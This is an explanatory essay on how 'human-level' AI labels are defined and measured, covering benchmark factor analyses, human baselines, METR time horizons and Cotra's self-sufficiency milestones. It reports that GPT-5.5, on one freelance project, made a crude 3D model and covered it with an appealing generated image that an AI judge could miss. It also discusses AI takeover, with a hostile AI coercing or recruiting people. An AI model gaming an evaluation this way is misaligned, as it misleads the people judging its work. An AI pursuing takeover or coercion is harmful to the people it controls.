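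The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. G captured 92% of the variation among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers' increasing specialization, and argues that the time trend can't explain it because each period was short. But the earlier period lasted about thirteen months and the later one six, so general progress had more time to inflate the earlier figure. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80%. When most models score near the maximum on an easy test, the small differences between them are less informative about ability, which would weaken the correlations. With seven models in each group, specialization is only one of several plausible explanations.

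He also reports a second component among the newest models, which separates mathematical and scientific reasoning from broad recall. This finding is based on four models, and he could not statistically confirm a second component in any of the larger groups.

After removing G from the scores, Krakauer finds that the remaining correlations between benchmarks are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is not evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another, as he concludes, because arithmetic alone would produce about the same figure. G gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. The five remainders then add up to about zero, so they can't all rise together, and if they vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −1/4. The pattern of particular pairs may still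 be a sign of specialization.

A larger and more recent dataset also has one dominant factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from 6 July 2026 on which 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Each configuration is a model at one effort setting, so some models appear more than once. The first component captured 79% of the variation, and the test Zhu had chosen in advance supported only one factor. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work or jobs requiring several steps and tools did not form a factor of their own.

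Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the others. For the work benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The three-factor summary did better only with the statistical methods that fitted best, and it did worse with another family of methods. So one number captures most of the differences between these models, but probably not all.

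Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a difference between models that a single score doesn't capture. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a large general component in benchmark scores and a much weaker second one. Models that score high on the second component are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and, to some extent, mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models. Epoch thinks this profile reflects the priorities of Anthropic, which develops Claude.

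Epoch suggests two reasons why so many AI abilities improve together. There may be one underlying ability, so that improving it makes the model better at everything. Or there may be many separate abilities, which developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same either way, but the reason matters for a label. If there is one underlying ability, an AI that matches Einstein in physics should soon do very well in other fields. If developers have to work on each ability separately, the same AI could remain a poor manager until someone trains it to manage. Epoch thinks the Claude profile is some evidence, though not strong, for the second explanation.

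### Why correlation doesn't make one name safe for AI

Even a perfect correlation between AI abilities wouldn't mean that AI has a human profile. Suppose three successive models score 60, 80 and 99 in mathematics and 20, 30 and 40 in managing a project, again as percentiles among professionals. The two sets of scores are almost perfectly correlated, so a statistician would find a very strong general factor. But the last model is outstanding at mathematics and below average at managing a project. The correlation shows that a model that beats other models in one domain will probably beat them in the other, but not how either result compares with people's.

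Most people do very well on certain abstract visual puzzles and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model a single capability number, acknowledges that one model may beat another at coding and lose to it at understanding images. The problem is worse when people are on the same scale, because a single number can't rank people above the models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

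The available benchmarks also leave out many abilities that matter for a label. Krakauer's five main benchmarks don't test anything like persuading a hostile audience or supervising staff for a year. The polymath and the AI in the opening example differ most in managing a project, and we can't tell from these data whether AI skill at this rises with other skills.

### Whether "human-level" needs a list of tasks

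*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" isn't a well-defined property. People differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks for comparing them or agreed way to combine the results. Even if we settled on a typical human, her abilities would suit the tasks people happen to face, and she would fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines.

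Majumdar replaces the claim "A is AGI" with AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). T is the set of possible tasks, μ is the probability of drawing each task (the task distribution), Π measures how well the system does, and B limits its resources. To qualify, the system has to reach a set standard on a large enough share of the tasks drawn from μ and meet several other conditions, such as learning from experience. Majumdar proves that the same system can qualify under one task distribution and fail under another.

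We can prove this by taking a system that is good at one task and bad at another, and putting all the probability on either task. Less extreme distributions can also change whether a system earns the label. Suppose the AI in the opening example succeeds at a task if it does at least as well as the polymath, and the label requires success on 75% of tasks. If the five domains are equally common, the AI succeeds on 80% of tasks and earns the label. If managing projects, the one domain where it fails, makes up 30% of tasks, it succeeds on only 70%, so it doesn't earn the label.

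Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can remove AGI status from any system that fails at something. His proof doesn't support this. It moves some of the probability onto a task that the system fails, and the amount moved must be larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, a system that never fails under the original distribution keeps its status unless more than 5% of the probability moves. If it already fails 2% of the time, a little over 3% has to move. Only a system right at the limit can lose its status through a tiny change.

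Another of his results connects task distributions to combination rules. If a system has to meet a standard under every possible distribution, its score is its score on its worst task, because one of those distributions contains only that task. The system therefore has to meet the standard on every task. This requirement is very severe but well defined. If an AI beat the best expert at every task on a list, nobody would need to know how common each task was. The result therefore allows a notion of AGI that is independent of the distribution, although Majumdar concludes that there is none, but this notion still depends on which tasks are on the list.

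Majumdar's argument doesn't rule out labels that state a task distribution, and he doesn't claim that it does. He concludes that strong claims of AGI are undefined unless the speaker specifies the tasks, the measure and the resources. A claim that an AI can do 95% of remote jobs in the US as they exist today largely specifies the tasks, though someone still has to decide whether to count jobs, workers or hours. The words "as they exist today" keep the distribution from changing as AI takes over some of the work.

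A label such as "human-level AI" depends on a choice of tasks, much as the inflation rate depends on a basket of goods. A pensioner who spends heavily on heating may face a different rate from a student who spends heavily on rent. Statisticians publish the basket, and people can argue that it is the wrong one, but few conclude that inflation doesn't exist. An objection to the choice of tasks is more damaging to someone who announces "human-level AI" and, when asked about a failure, replies that the failed task doesn't count.

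### When a rough label is enough

Speakers can also reasonably leave the distribution unstated because the choice often makes no difference. An AI at the 10th percentile in all five domains of the opening example would fail to match the polymath under every combination rule and every mix of those tasks, and an AI better than the best professional in each domain would match the polymath under all of them. A rough label is good enough in either case.

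The defence gets weaker once an AI passes in some domains and fails in others, and this stage can last a long time. Computers could do arithmetic better than any person decades before they could hold a conversation. OpenAI's systems are at this stage in research, since they can produce new mathematical results but still often need help with longer tasks. Whether AI has reached the level of a top human researcher now depends heavily on how much of a researcher's job is proving theorems and how much is keeping a long project going.

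## How is an AI's performance measured against human experts?

To compare an AI with people, testers have to give people the same tasks as the AI and record how they do. Testing people is slower and more expensive than testing software, so many human baselines come from only a few people. Comparing AI with people across several benchmarks also requires combining studies that recruited different people under different rules.

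### Making a human baseline

Testers recruit people, give them the tasks, score the results and reduce the scores to one figure. Their choices at each step can change how the AI compares, even if the AI stays the same.

The choice of people can greatly change how an AI compares with humans. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. A model that scored 70% would do much better than the student but much worse than the medallist. Each baseline is also a single person, and another PhD student might have scored 20% or 60%. In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected these and other scores from published studies. On OSWorld, which tests how well an AI operates computer programs, the human score of 72.4% comes from computer science students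 who didn't know the software. People who used it every day would probably have done better.

Pooling people's answers raises the human score. If five people each have a 77% chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 92% of the time. On the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the average crowd worker scored 77%, while a panel scored 98% under a rule that required only two of its members to succeed. The human score of 35% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also counts every problem that any of several teams, totaling 40 people, solved in four and a half hours with internet access.

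A model's ranking against humans also depends on how much time and how many attempts it is allowed. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how a version of its o1 model was tested on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under the contestants' rules, with ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, above the threshold for a gold medal.

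The effect of pay is harder to assess because it depends on how pay changes people's effort. A crowd worker who earns a fixed amount per answer has a reason to hurry, while a bonus for correct answers gives the worker a reason to check them. If a study doesn't report what it paid participants, readers can't tell how hard they tried.

Many studies don't report who took a test and how. Wei and colleagues (2025) argued at ICML, a machine learning conference, that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and AI. They also proposed a checklist for better baselines, which the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab recommends as a standard for recording these details.

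Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developers should state how many people took part in the human test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human test and the AI's. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

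### Two groups of experts on one test

GPQA is a set of science questions that experts with PhDs wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Its most widely used part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In the original study, people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 81.2% on it. PhD-level experts whom OpenAI later recruited scored 69.7%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab labels both groups "domain expert", although their scores differ by 11.5 percentage points, or about 23 questions.

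Part of the gap probably comes from how the Diamond questions were chosen. The selection favoured questions that GPQA's own experts had answered correctly and most of its non-experts had got wrong. This raised the original experts' scores, because questions they had missed were more likely to be left out. OpenAI's experts had no such advantage. The non-experts, who had PhDs or were studying for them in other fields, scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing on a test with four choices per question.

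The gap mattered in September 2024, when OpenAI announced that o1 had become the first model to surpass human experts on this test. o1 scored 77.3%, higher than the experts OpenAI had recruited but lower than the original ones. Its scores ranged from 93% in physics to 65% in chemistry. OpenAI added that the result didn't mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

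Later models scored so far above both baselines that the choice between them stopped mattering. OpenAI reported a score of 92% for GPT-5.2, and by then it gave the expert baseline simply as 70%. A vague baseline is most harmful when models score close to it, which is also when companies are most likely to announce that their models have reached expert level.

### Putting people on a scale built for models

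The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used its collection of human scores to extend the Rosetta Stone method, which gives each AI model a single capability number. The method uses a large table of models' benchmark scores to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that a model scores higher the further its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. This can put models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The capability numbers have no obvious meaning, so the lab added groups of people to the table as if they were models.

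| Group | Estimated capability | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

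On this scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores level with the domain experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the table, scores 2.81. The Policy Lab concludes that the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It limits this claim to technical and scientific benchmarks.

The last column shows how little evidence each group has. The Policy Lab acknowledges that most groups have only two to four data points, and some of these aren't ordinary test results. The experts' score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. The committee's 79.6% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with one another. The two MATH scores come from problems of all difficulty levels, but the Policy Lab uses them only for the hardest level.

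The top performers are the medallist and one leading player of GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. o1 had already outscored the medallist on MATH in 2024, with 94.8%, so the top performers' large lead over GPT-5 probably comes more from GeoBench than from mathematics. This evidence is too weak to support the Policy Lab's claim that elite individual performance remains out of reach for now.

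### How the average person came out above the experts

The table leaves out eight of the 38 benchmarks. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used all 38, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

This happened because the scale rates a benchmark as hard if AI models do badly on it. Many common-sense tests are easy for people but have been hard for AI. On one test of visual physics, for example, three volunteers answered every question correctly, and the scale treats that as a sign of great ability, as it would for a model. Most of the results for average humans came from tests of this kind, while those for the skilled generalists came almost entirely from difficult technical tests. A chemist would presumably do well on the common-sense questions too, but she got no credit for them because no study had tested her on them.

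When the Policy Lab filled some of the gaps in its data with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, but the average human still ranked too high. The Lab suspects that missing data also explains this remaining problem, since it had no scores for average people on the hard benchmarks.

For its main results, the Policy Lab kept only benchmarks where roughly the same things are difficult for people and AI. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare technical skills. But it leaves out much of the unevenness in AI's abilities relative to people's, so it isn't surprising that the models seem to overtake each human group in turn.

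A commenter objected that the claims can't be true in the ordinary sense, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. He thought the names of the groups obscured a more modest finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. The Policy Lab replied that it had never claimed AI could replace these people. It said experts had taken the tests, with limited time, and scored lower than leading models, so "domain expert level" correctly described the models' accuracy on those tests.

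The reply is fair as far as the scores go, but the label is open to the same misunderstanding as "PhD-level".

### Judging finished work

Another approach is to give an AI and a professional the same task and ask other people to compare the results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, did this for OpenAI with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They chose occupations that people do mostly on a computer, from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and completed each one. A task might be to prepare a quote for a client or a report on an insurance claim, and the average task takes a professional about seven hours.

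The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. Other professionals in the same occupation compare unlabeled AI and human versions, then pick the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The judges could sometimes guess which version came from an AI, because Claude's responses tended to be in the first person and Grok's occasionally included the name "Grok". Two human judges agreed 71% of the time.

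When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Small differences probably mean little, since the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored lower than GPT-5.5, at 82.3%.

Two equally good professionals would each score a little above 50% on this measure, because a tie counts as a success for both. If 14% of comparisons are ties, each would score 57%. GPT-5.5 scores well above that, so the professionals' peers judge its work on these tasks to be, on average, at least as good as the professionals'. However, a win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are, because a loss due to ugly formatting counts the same as a loss due to invented figures.

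*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects, mostly ones that freelancers on Upwork had already completed for paying clients. The projects include 3D models, architectural drawings, animated advertisements and musical arrangements. On average, they took the freelancers 29 hours and cost about $630, though half cost $200 or less. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

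The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at launch. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, from a stage when evaluators had judged only 218 of the projects.)

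A human would not score 100% on this index either. The freelancers' projects are all successes because Mazeika and colleagues selected them as examples of good work. If they hired a second freelancer for each project, some of the results would be worse than the original. Until somebody tries this, we won't know what score an AI would need to match the reliability of a typical freelancer.

Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, reports that evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. However, when only about 3% of the AI's work is acceptable, two evaluators who each approved a random 3% of it would agree about 94% of the time, so the reported figure is limited evidence that the evaluations are reliable. High agreement will be stronger evidence as the AI's success rate rises.

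### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals on 85% of tasks in one test and 6% in the other. The table compares the two.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical result | Text, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio and designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
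| Human version | Judges see it without a label | Evaluators use it as the reference |
| Success | Judges prefer the AI's version or call a tie | A client would accept it as at least as good |

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) attributes the low scores on the Remote Labor Index to the length of the projects and to AI's general weakness with images, sound and video. The Center for AI Safety later found that AI is no less successful on projects that took people longer, and may even be slightly more successful, which suggests that length is not the main cause. Models still can't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

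The type of work better explains the gap between the two scores. Evaluators of the Remote Labor Index must be able to inspect the results by eye or ear in a web browser, which favours multimedia projects and excludes work such as back-end programming. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do best. So GPT-5.5 could be excellent at an insurance investigator's written work and poor at animation, and both scores would be accurate.

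The AI's tools and time limit also affect the result. Brand and Burnham note that models in the first round of the Remote Labor Index had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now allows 24 hours and provides more than 30 professional applications. It also adds a second AI agent that criticises the work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The budget is $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may therefore come from these changes.

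Neither test covers a whole job. In both, the AI gets complete instructions, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants, ask questions and respond to feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when they got less context. Brand and Burnham expect that even an AI with a perfect score on these benchmarks would not entirely replace workers, who would spend more of their time delegating and checking.

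*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study with the same limit. It gathered over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 job tasks and found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But it included only tasks that a language model can address with text, so it would not have detected a gap between writing and animation.

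Evaluations on this scale are expensive, so there is an incentive to use AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until the overall success rate it gave earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human evaluators gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of that model. It made a crude model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture. A judge can only catch this by opening the 3D file and inspecting the model, and AI judges are bad at operating that kind of software. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help to track progress, but it can't establish whether an AI has reached a professional standard.

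### Comparison by working time

METR compares AI with people by how long tasks take. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

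To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. We can write it as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time people need, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For t, METR normally uses the geometric mean of the times of people who completed the task. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours. A fourth person who gives up has no effect, which could make hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than an employee who works on similar things every day.

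In its January 2026 figures, METR put GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes and GPT-5 at about three and a half hours. It put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The horizon is much shorter if the AI has to be more reliable. As of February 2026, the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success but only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. By the formula, these figures imply a β of about 0.53, a very gentle slope. The resulting curve predicts a success rate of about 58% on eight-hour tasks and 37% on forty-hour ones. It would also put the 99% horizon at about nine seconds, which suggests that it shouldn't be extended that far. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require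 many more tasks and even a few broken ones would distort the result.

A gentle slope also makes the 50% horizon sensitive to small errors in the measured success rate. If Opus 4.6's true success rate on 14.5-hour tasks were 45% instead of 50%, its horizon would be about ten hours. METR has too few tasks of about 14.5 hours to tell these two rates apart.

METR's revisions show how much the choice of tasks and method can affect its estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a larger set of tasks and new testing software raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The figure of about 12 hours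 for Opus 4.6 includes this correction.

The horizon doesn't account for how often people fail, so an AI with a 16-hour horizon isn't necessarily a 16-hour AGI in Ngo's sense. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can do a day of an employee's work. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or outside contractor could do without knowing the project, and its tasks have clear goals that a computer can check. AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

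METR has found similar growth in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The method may not apply to some kinds of work, because it assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety's results show that this isn't true of freelance projects. If an AI can do one 30-hour project but fails at another that takes two hours, no single time horizon would help a client decide which of them to give it.

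## Can capability levels be defined without matching a human?

Some writers define capability levels by what an AI system changes instead of by whose performance it matches. They ask how much the system speeds up a company's work, what would keep running if the people left, what harm it makes possible, or which real jobs it can finish. Most of these definitions still refer to people, usually by using them as a unit of measurement or by imagining them removed from the work.

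### Speeding up a company's researchers

Greenblatt introduced TEDAI as a late stage on a scale of this kind. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he calls a system an "Nx AI" if it helps an AI company make more powerful AI as much as having its employees think and work N times faster would. As with TEDAI, the employees in the comparison can use only AI from January 2023.

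The company can spend no more on running the AI than it spends on salaries. Without this limit, it could reach a higher N just by running more copies of the same system. The company also gets a reasonable time, such as six months, to bring the AI into wide use. It cannot train the AI further or find better ways to draw out its abilities in that time, because N would then describe a better system than the one it started with.

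A 3x AI doesn't make AI progress three times as fast. Greenblatt assumes that about two-fifths of progress comes from better software, and faster staff help only with that part. They also run short of computing power for their experiments. If c is the share of the extra speed that this shortage cancels, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

2/5 × (1 + (N − 1)(1 − c)) + 3/5.

He guesses that c is about 25% for a 3x AI and expects it to grow with N. He also suggests another starting guess, that software progress speeds up only by the square root of N. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

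| Assumption about computing | Overall speed-up, 3x AI | Overall speed-up, 10x AI |
|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Greenblatt's main guess | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Shortage cancels half the extra speed | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Software speeds up by the square root of N | 1.3 | 1.9 |

This is why Greenblatt measures labour rather than overall progress. Two people can agree that a system is a 10x AI but disagree about computing, so that one expects progress to double and the other expects it to quadruple.

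The definition still depends partly on the organisation. Suppose two companies each have a thousand employees, but one pays them $1 million a year each and the other pays $300,000. Under the definition, the first can spend $1 billion on running the AI and the second only $300 million, so the same system could have a higher N at the first company. N also depends on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, divide up a task and check its work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expects fairly simple improvements in scaffolding to make current models significantly more useful.

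Nobody can observe N directly, because no company has employees who work three times faster. Researchers can time people with and without AI on particular tasks, but a speed-up on one task isn't the same as N. If programming takes up half of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times as fast, she finishes the week's work in 55% of the time, an overall speed-up of only about 1.8 times.

A reader of the proposal pointed out that developers of reasoning models already use other AI systems to write training data and grade answers. If this kind of training wouldn't work without AI, staff working twice as fast might not be able to replace the AI, and a model as ordinary as GPT-4.1 might already be more than a 2x AI. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and admitted that this makes the definition less precise. He also offered a narrower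 definition that counts only how much AI increases research engineers' productivity.

The narrower version could miss an AI that does little for engineers but is so good at mass-producing training environments that it causes very rapid progress. One proposed fix is to treat the threshold as met either when AI doubles the labour humans would typically do, or when overall progress becomes more than 1.5 times as fast, whatever the cause. That would catch both cases, but the second condition would again count the outside factors that Greenblatt wanted to exclude.

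### Removing the humans

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, asks what would happen to a sector of the economy if people could no longer work in it. Farm output would fall to zero because tractors and harvesters, which do most of the physical work, would not operate on their own. Taking away the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because the work depends on both people and machines.

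In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines three thresholds in these terms. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce some output without people, however badly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing all the humans. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the humans would raise productivity, as in chess, where a human partner can now do no better than accept every move the computer suggests.

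Cotra applies the thresholds to two domains that she expects to determine how fast the others progress, which gives six milestones. One of them, AI production, includes chips, the factories and equipment that make them, power plants, and everything else needed to make and run AI.

| | AI research without people | AI production without people |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Some progress continues | Some output continues |
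| Parity | Progress slows less than it would without AIs | Output falls less than it would without AIs |
| Supremacy | Progress speeds up | Output rises |

She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy. At research parity, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she expects research supremacy to follow soon afterwards. The resulting AIs could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control. She argues that by production supremacy, people would be worse than useless in any physical contest whose result an alien could judge, such as launching something into space or mining ore.

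An AI research force could be worse than people at every task and still be adequate, provided it made some progress without them. The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to adequacy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. If the AIs need people for any essential part of the supervision or the other 74%, removing the people would still stop the work.

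Parity is easier to misread. If losing its staff would cut a company's output by 95% and losing its AI would cut it by 97%, the company has reached parity, even though its AI alone would produce only 5% of that output. The AI Futures Project's newer test for an automated coder is whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI, which is a parity test with the same weakness. Cotra's own definition of "full automation" of AI research uses a fixed threshold instead. Firing all the technical staff at the leading company would have to slow progress by less than 25%, a number she calls pretty arbitrary.

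### Noticing the first threshold

Cotra concedes that AIs may reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company has a reason to hand research over to AIs that can only just keep it going. Her best guess is that today's agents would get catastrophically stuck within weeks if they took over the research. She isn't sure, though, because tens of thousands of them writing huge amounts of bad code for years might advance the field a little.

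A small experiment could come close to her thought experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same research tasks to teams of people, teams of AIs, and mixed teams. Any progress by the AI teams would be some evidence of adequacy. Beating the human teams would point to parity, and beating the mixed teams would point to supremacy. The mixed teams' results would depend on their rules for working together, because a team whose human member only approves the AI's work tests something different from one whose members divide the work.

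Most such tests also last hours or days, but Cotra asks whether AIs get stuck after weeks. A company could test this by letting a group of agents run a real research programme alone for several months. That would be expensive and would mean leaving AIs to improve AI without supervision, one of the situations people want these thresholds to warn them about.

### An AI population that needs nobody

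In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) also proposes a milestone for the whole AI industry. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the AIs might make room for copies by writing more efficient software. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build power plants to run them. They would also have to repair whatever wore out and find substitutes for materials that ran short.

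Whether an AI passes depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still maintained the power plants, an AI that could have learned to maintain them might lose its electricity before it had built the robots. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the milestone. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own production as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about something important in the future.

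She chose the milestone because her job involves asking whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But she notes in Planned Obsolescence that they might take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for physical work. The absence of self-sufficient AI is therefore some reassurance about extinction, but much less about takeover.

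In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could stop needing humans. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, has seen simpler robots spread more slowly than he expected. In about 2020, he visited a company whose delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, already seemed to work well. Six years later, the company was much larger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held them back.

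He thinks robots are still far from matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can grip something without crushing it. Repair may be an even harder problem. A self-sufficient population of robots has to do all its own repairs, so it will shrink if each robot works for 100 hours before failing and then takes 120 hours of other robots' work to fix. A company that sells robots can tolerate that ratio for a while because people supply the extra labour. Human bodies also heal, and nobody knows how to manufacture anything comparable.

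Lee's other doubt concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could rediscover it through reading and trial and error. She also thinks today's robots are limited mainly by their brains, not their bodies, and that AI might do without robots by inventing small, self-replicating, partly biological machines.

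Her reply about profit is fairly convincing for chip factories, where demand already exceeds supply, but less so for the thousands of other industries that support them. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and keep a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Production could then grow enormously without ever becoming self-sufficient.

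The disagreement suggests that the number of people an AI population still needs would be a better measure than a single threshold. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain it, but she can imagine AI needing only a thousand unskilled workers who wear head cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks that number is much too low because the work is spread across the world. For example, someone has to be in Chile to free a jammed machine in a Chilean mine.

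Researchers could estimate how many workers production still needs by listing the jobs at each stage, and then track how that number falls. This would give some warning before the last worker became unnecessary. Cotra thinks the number matters most when it reaches the thousands or hundreds, because a hostile AI might then find enough people to coerce or recruit.

### Naming the danger or the effect

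Some critics of "human-level" think the phrase has only ever been a proxy for more specific questions. People who ask when AI will reach human level may want to know when it could speed up research, replace most workers, attack computer networks, or deserve moral consideration. These may happen years apart, so the critics would name each one and ask which abilities it requires. The lack of an ability would then be reassuring only if the outcome in question requires that ability.

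An AI may also achieve the same result as a human in a different way. The first chess programs to beat world champions probably evaluated positions less well than the players they beat, but they searched through far more moves. Similarly, an AI researcher with poor judgement about which ideas are promising might compensate by trying all of them. As Greenblatt argues in *ryan greenblatt's shortform*, AI that surpasses an entry-level researcher could seriously accelerate AI research because it is fast, cheap and superhuman at some narrow tasks. The label "entry-level" would badly understate its effect.

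Matching people may not be enough for a dramatic effect either. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Whether fully automating AI research would cause one depends largely on a quantity r, which compares how fast the automated workforce grows with how much harder new discoveries become. Progress fades if r is below 1, but if r is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research labour to bring the next one sooner.

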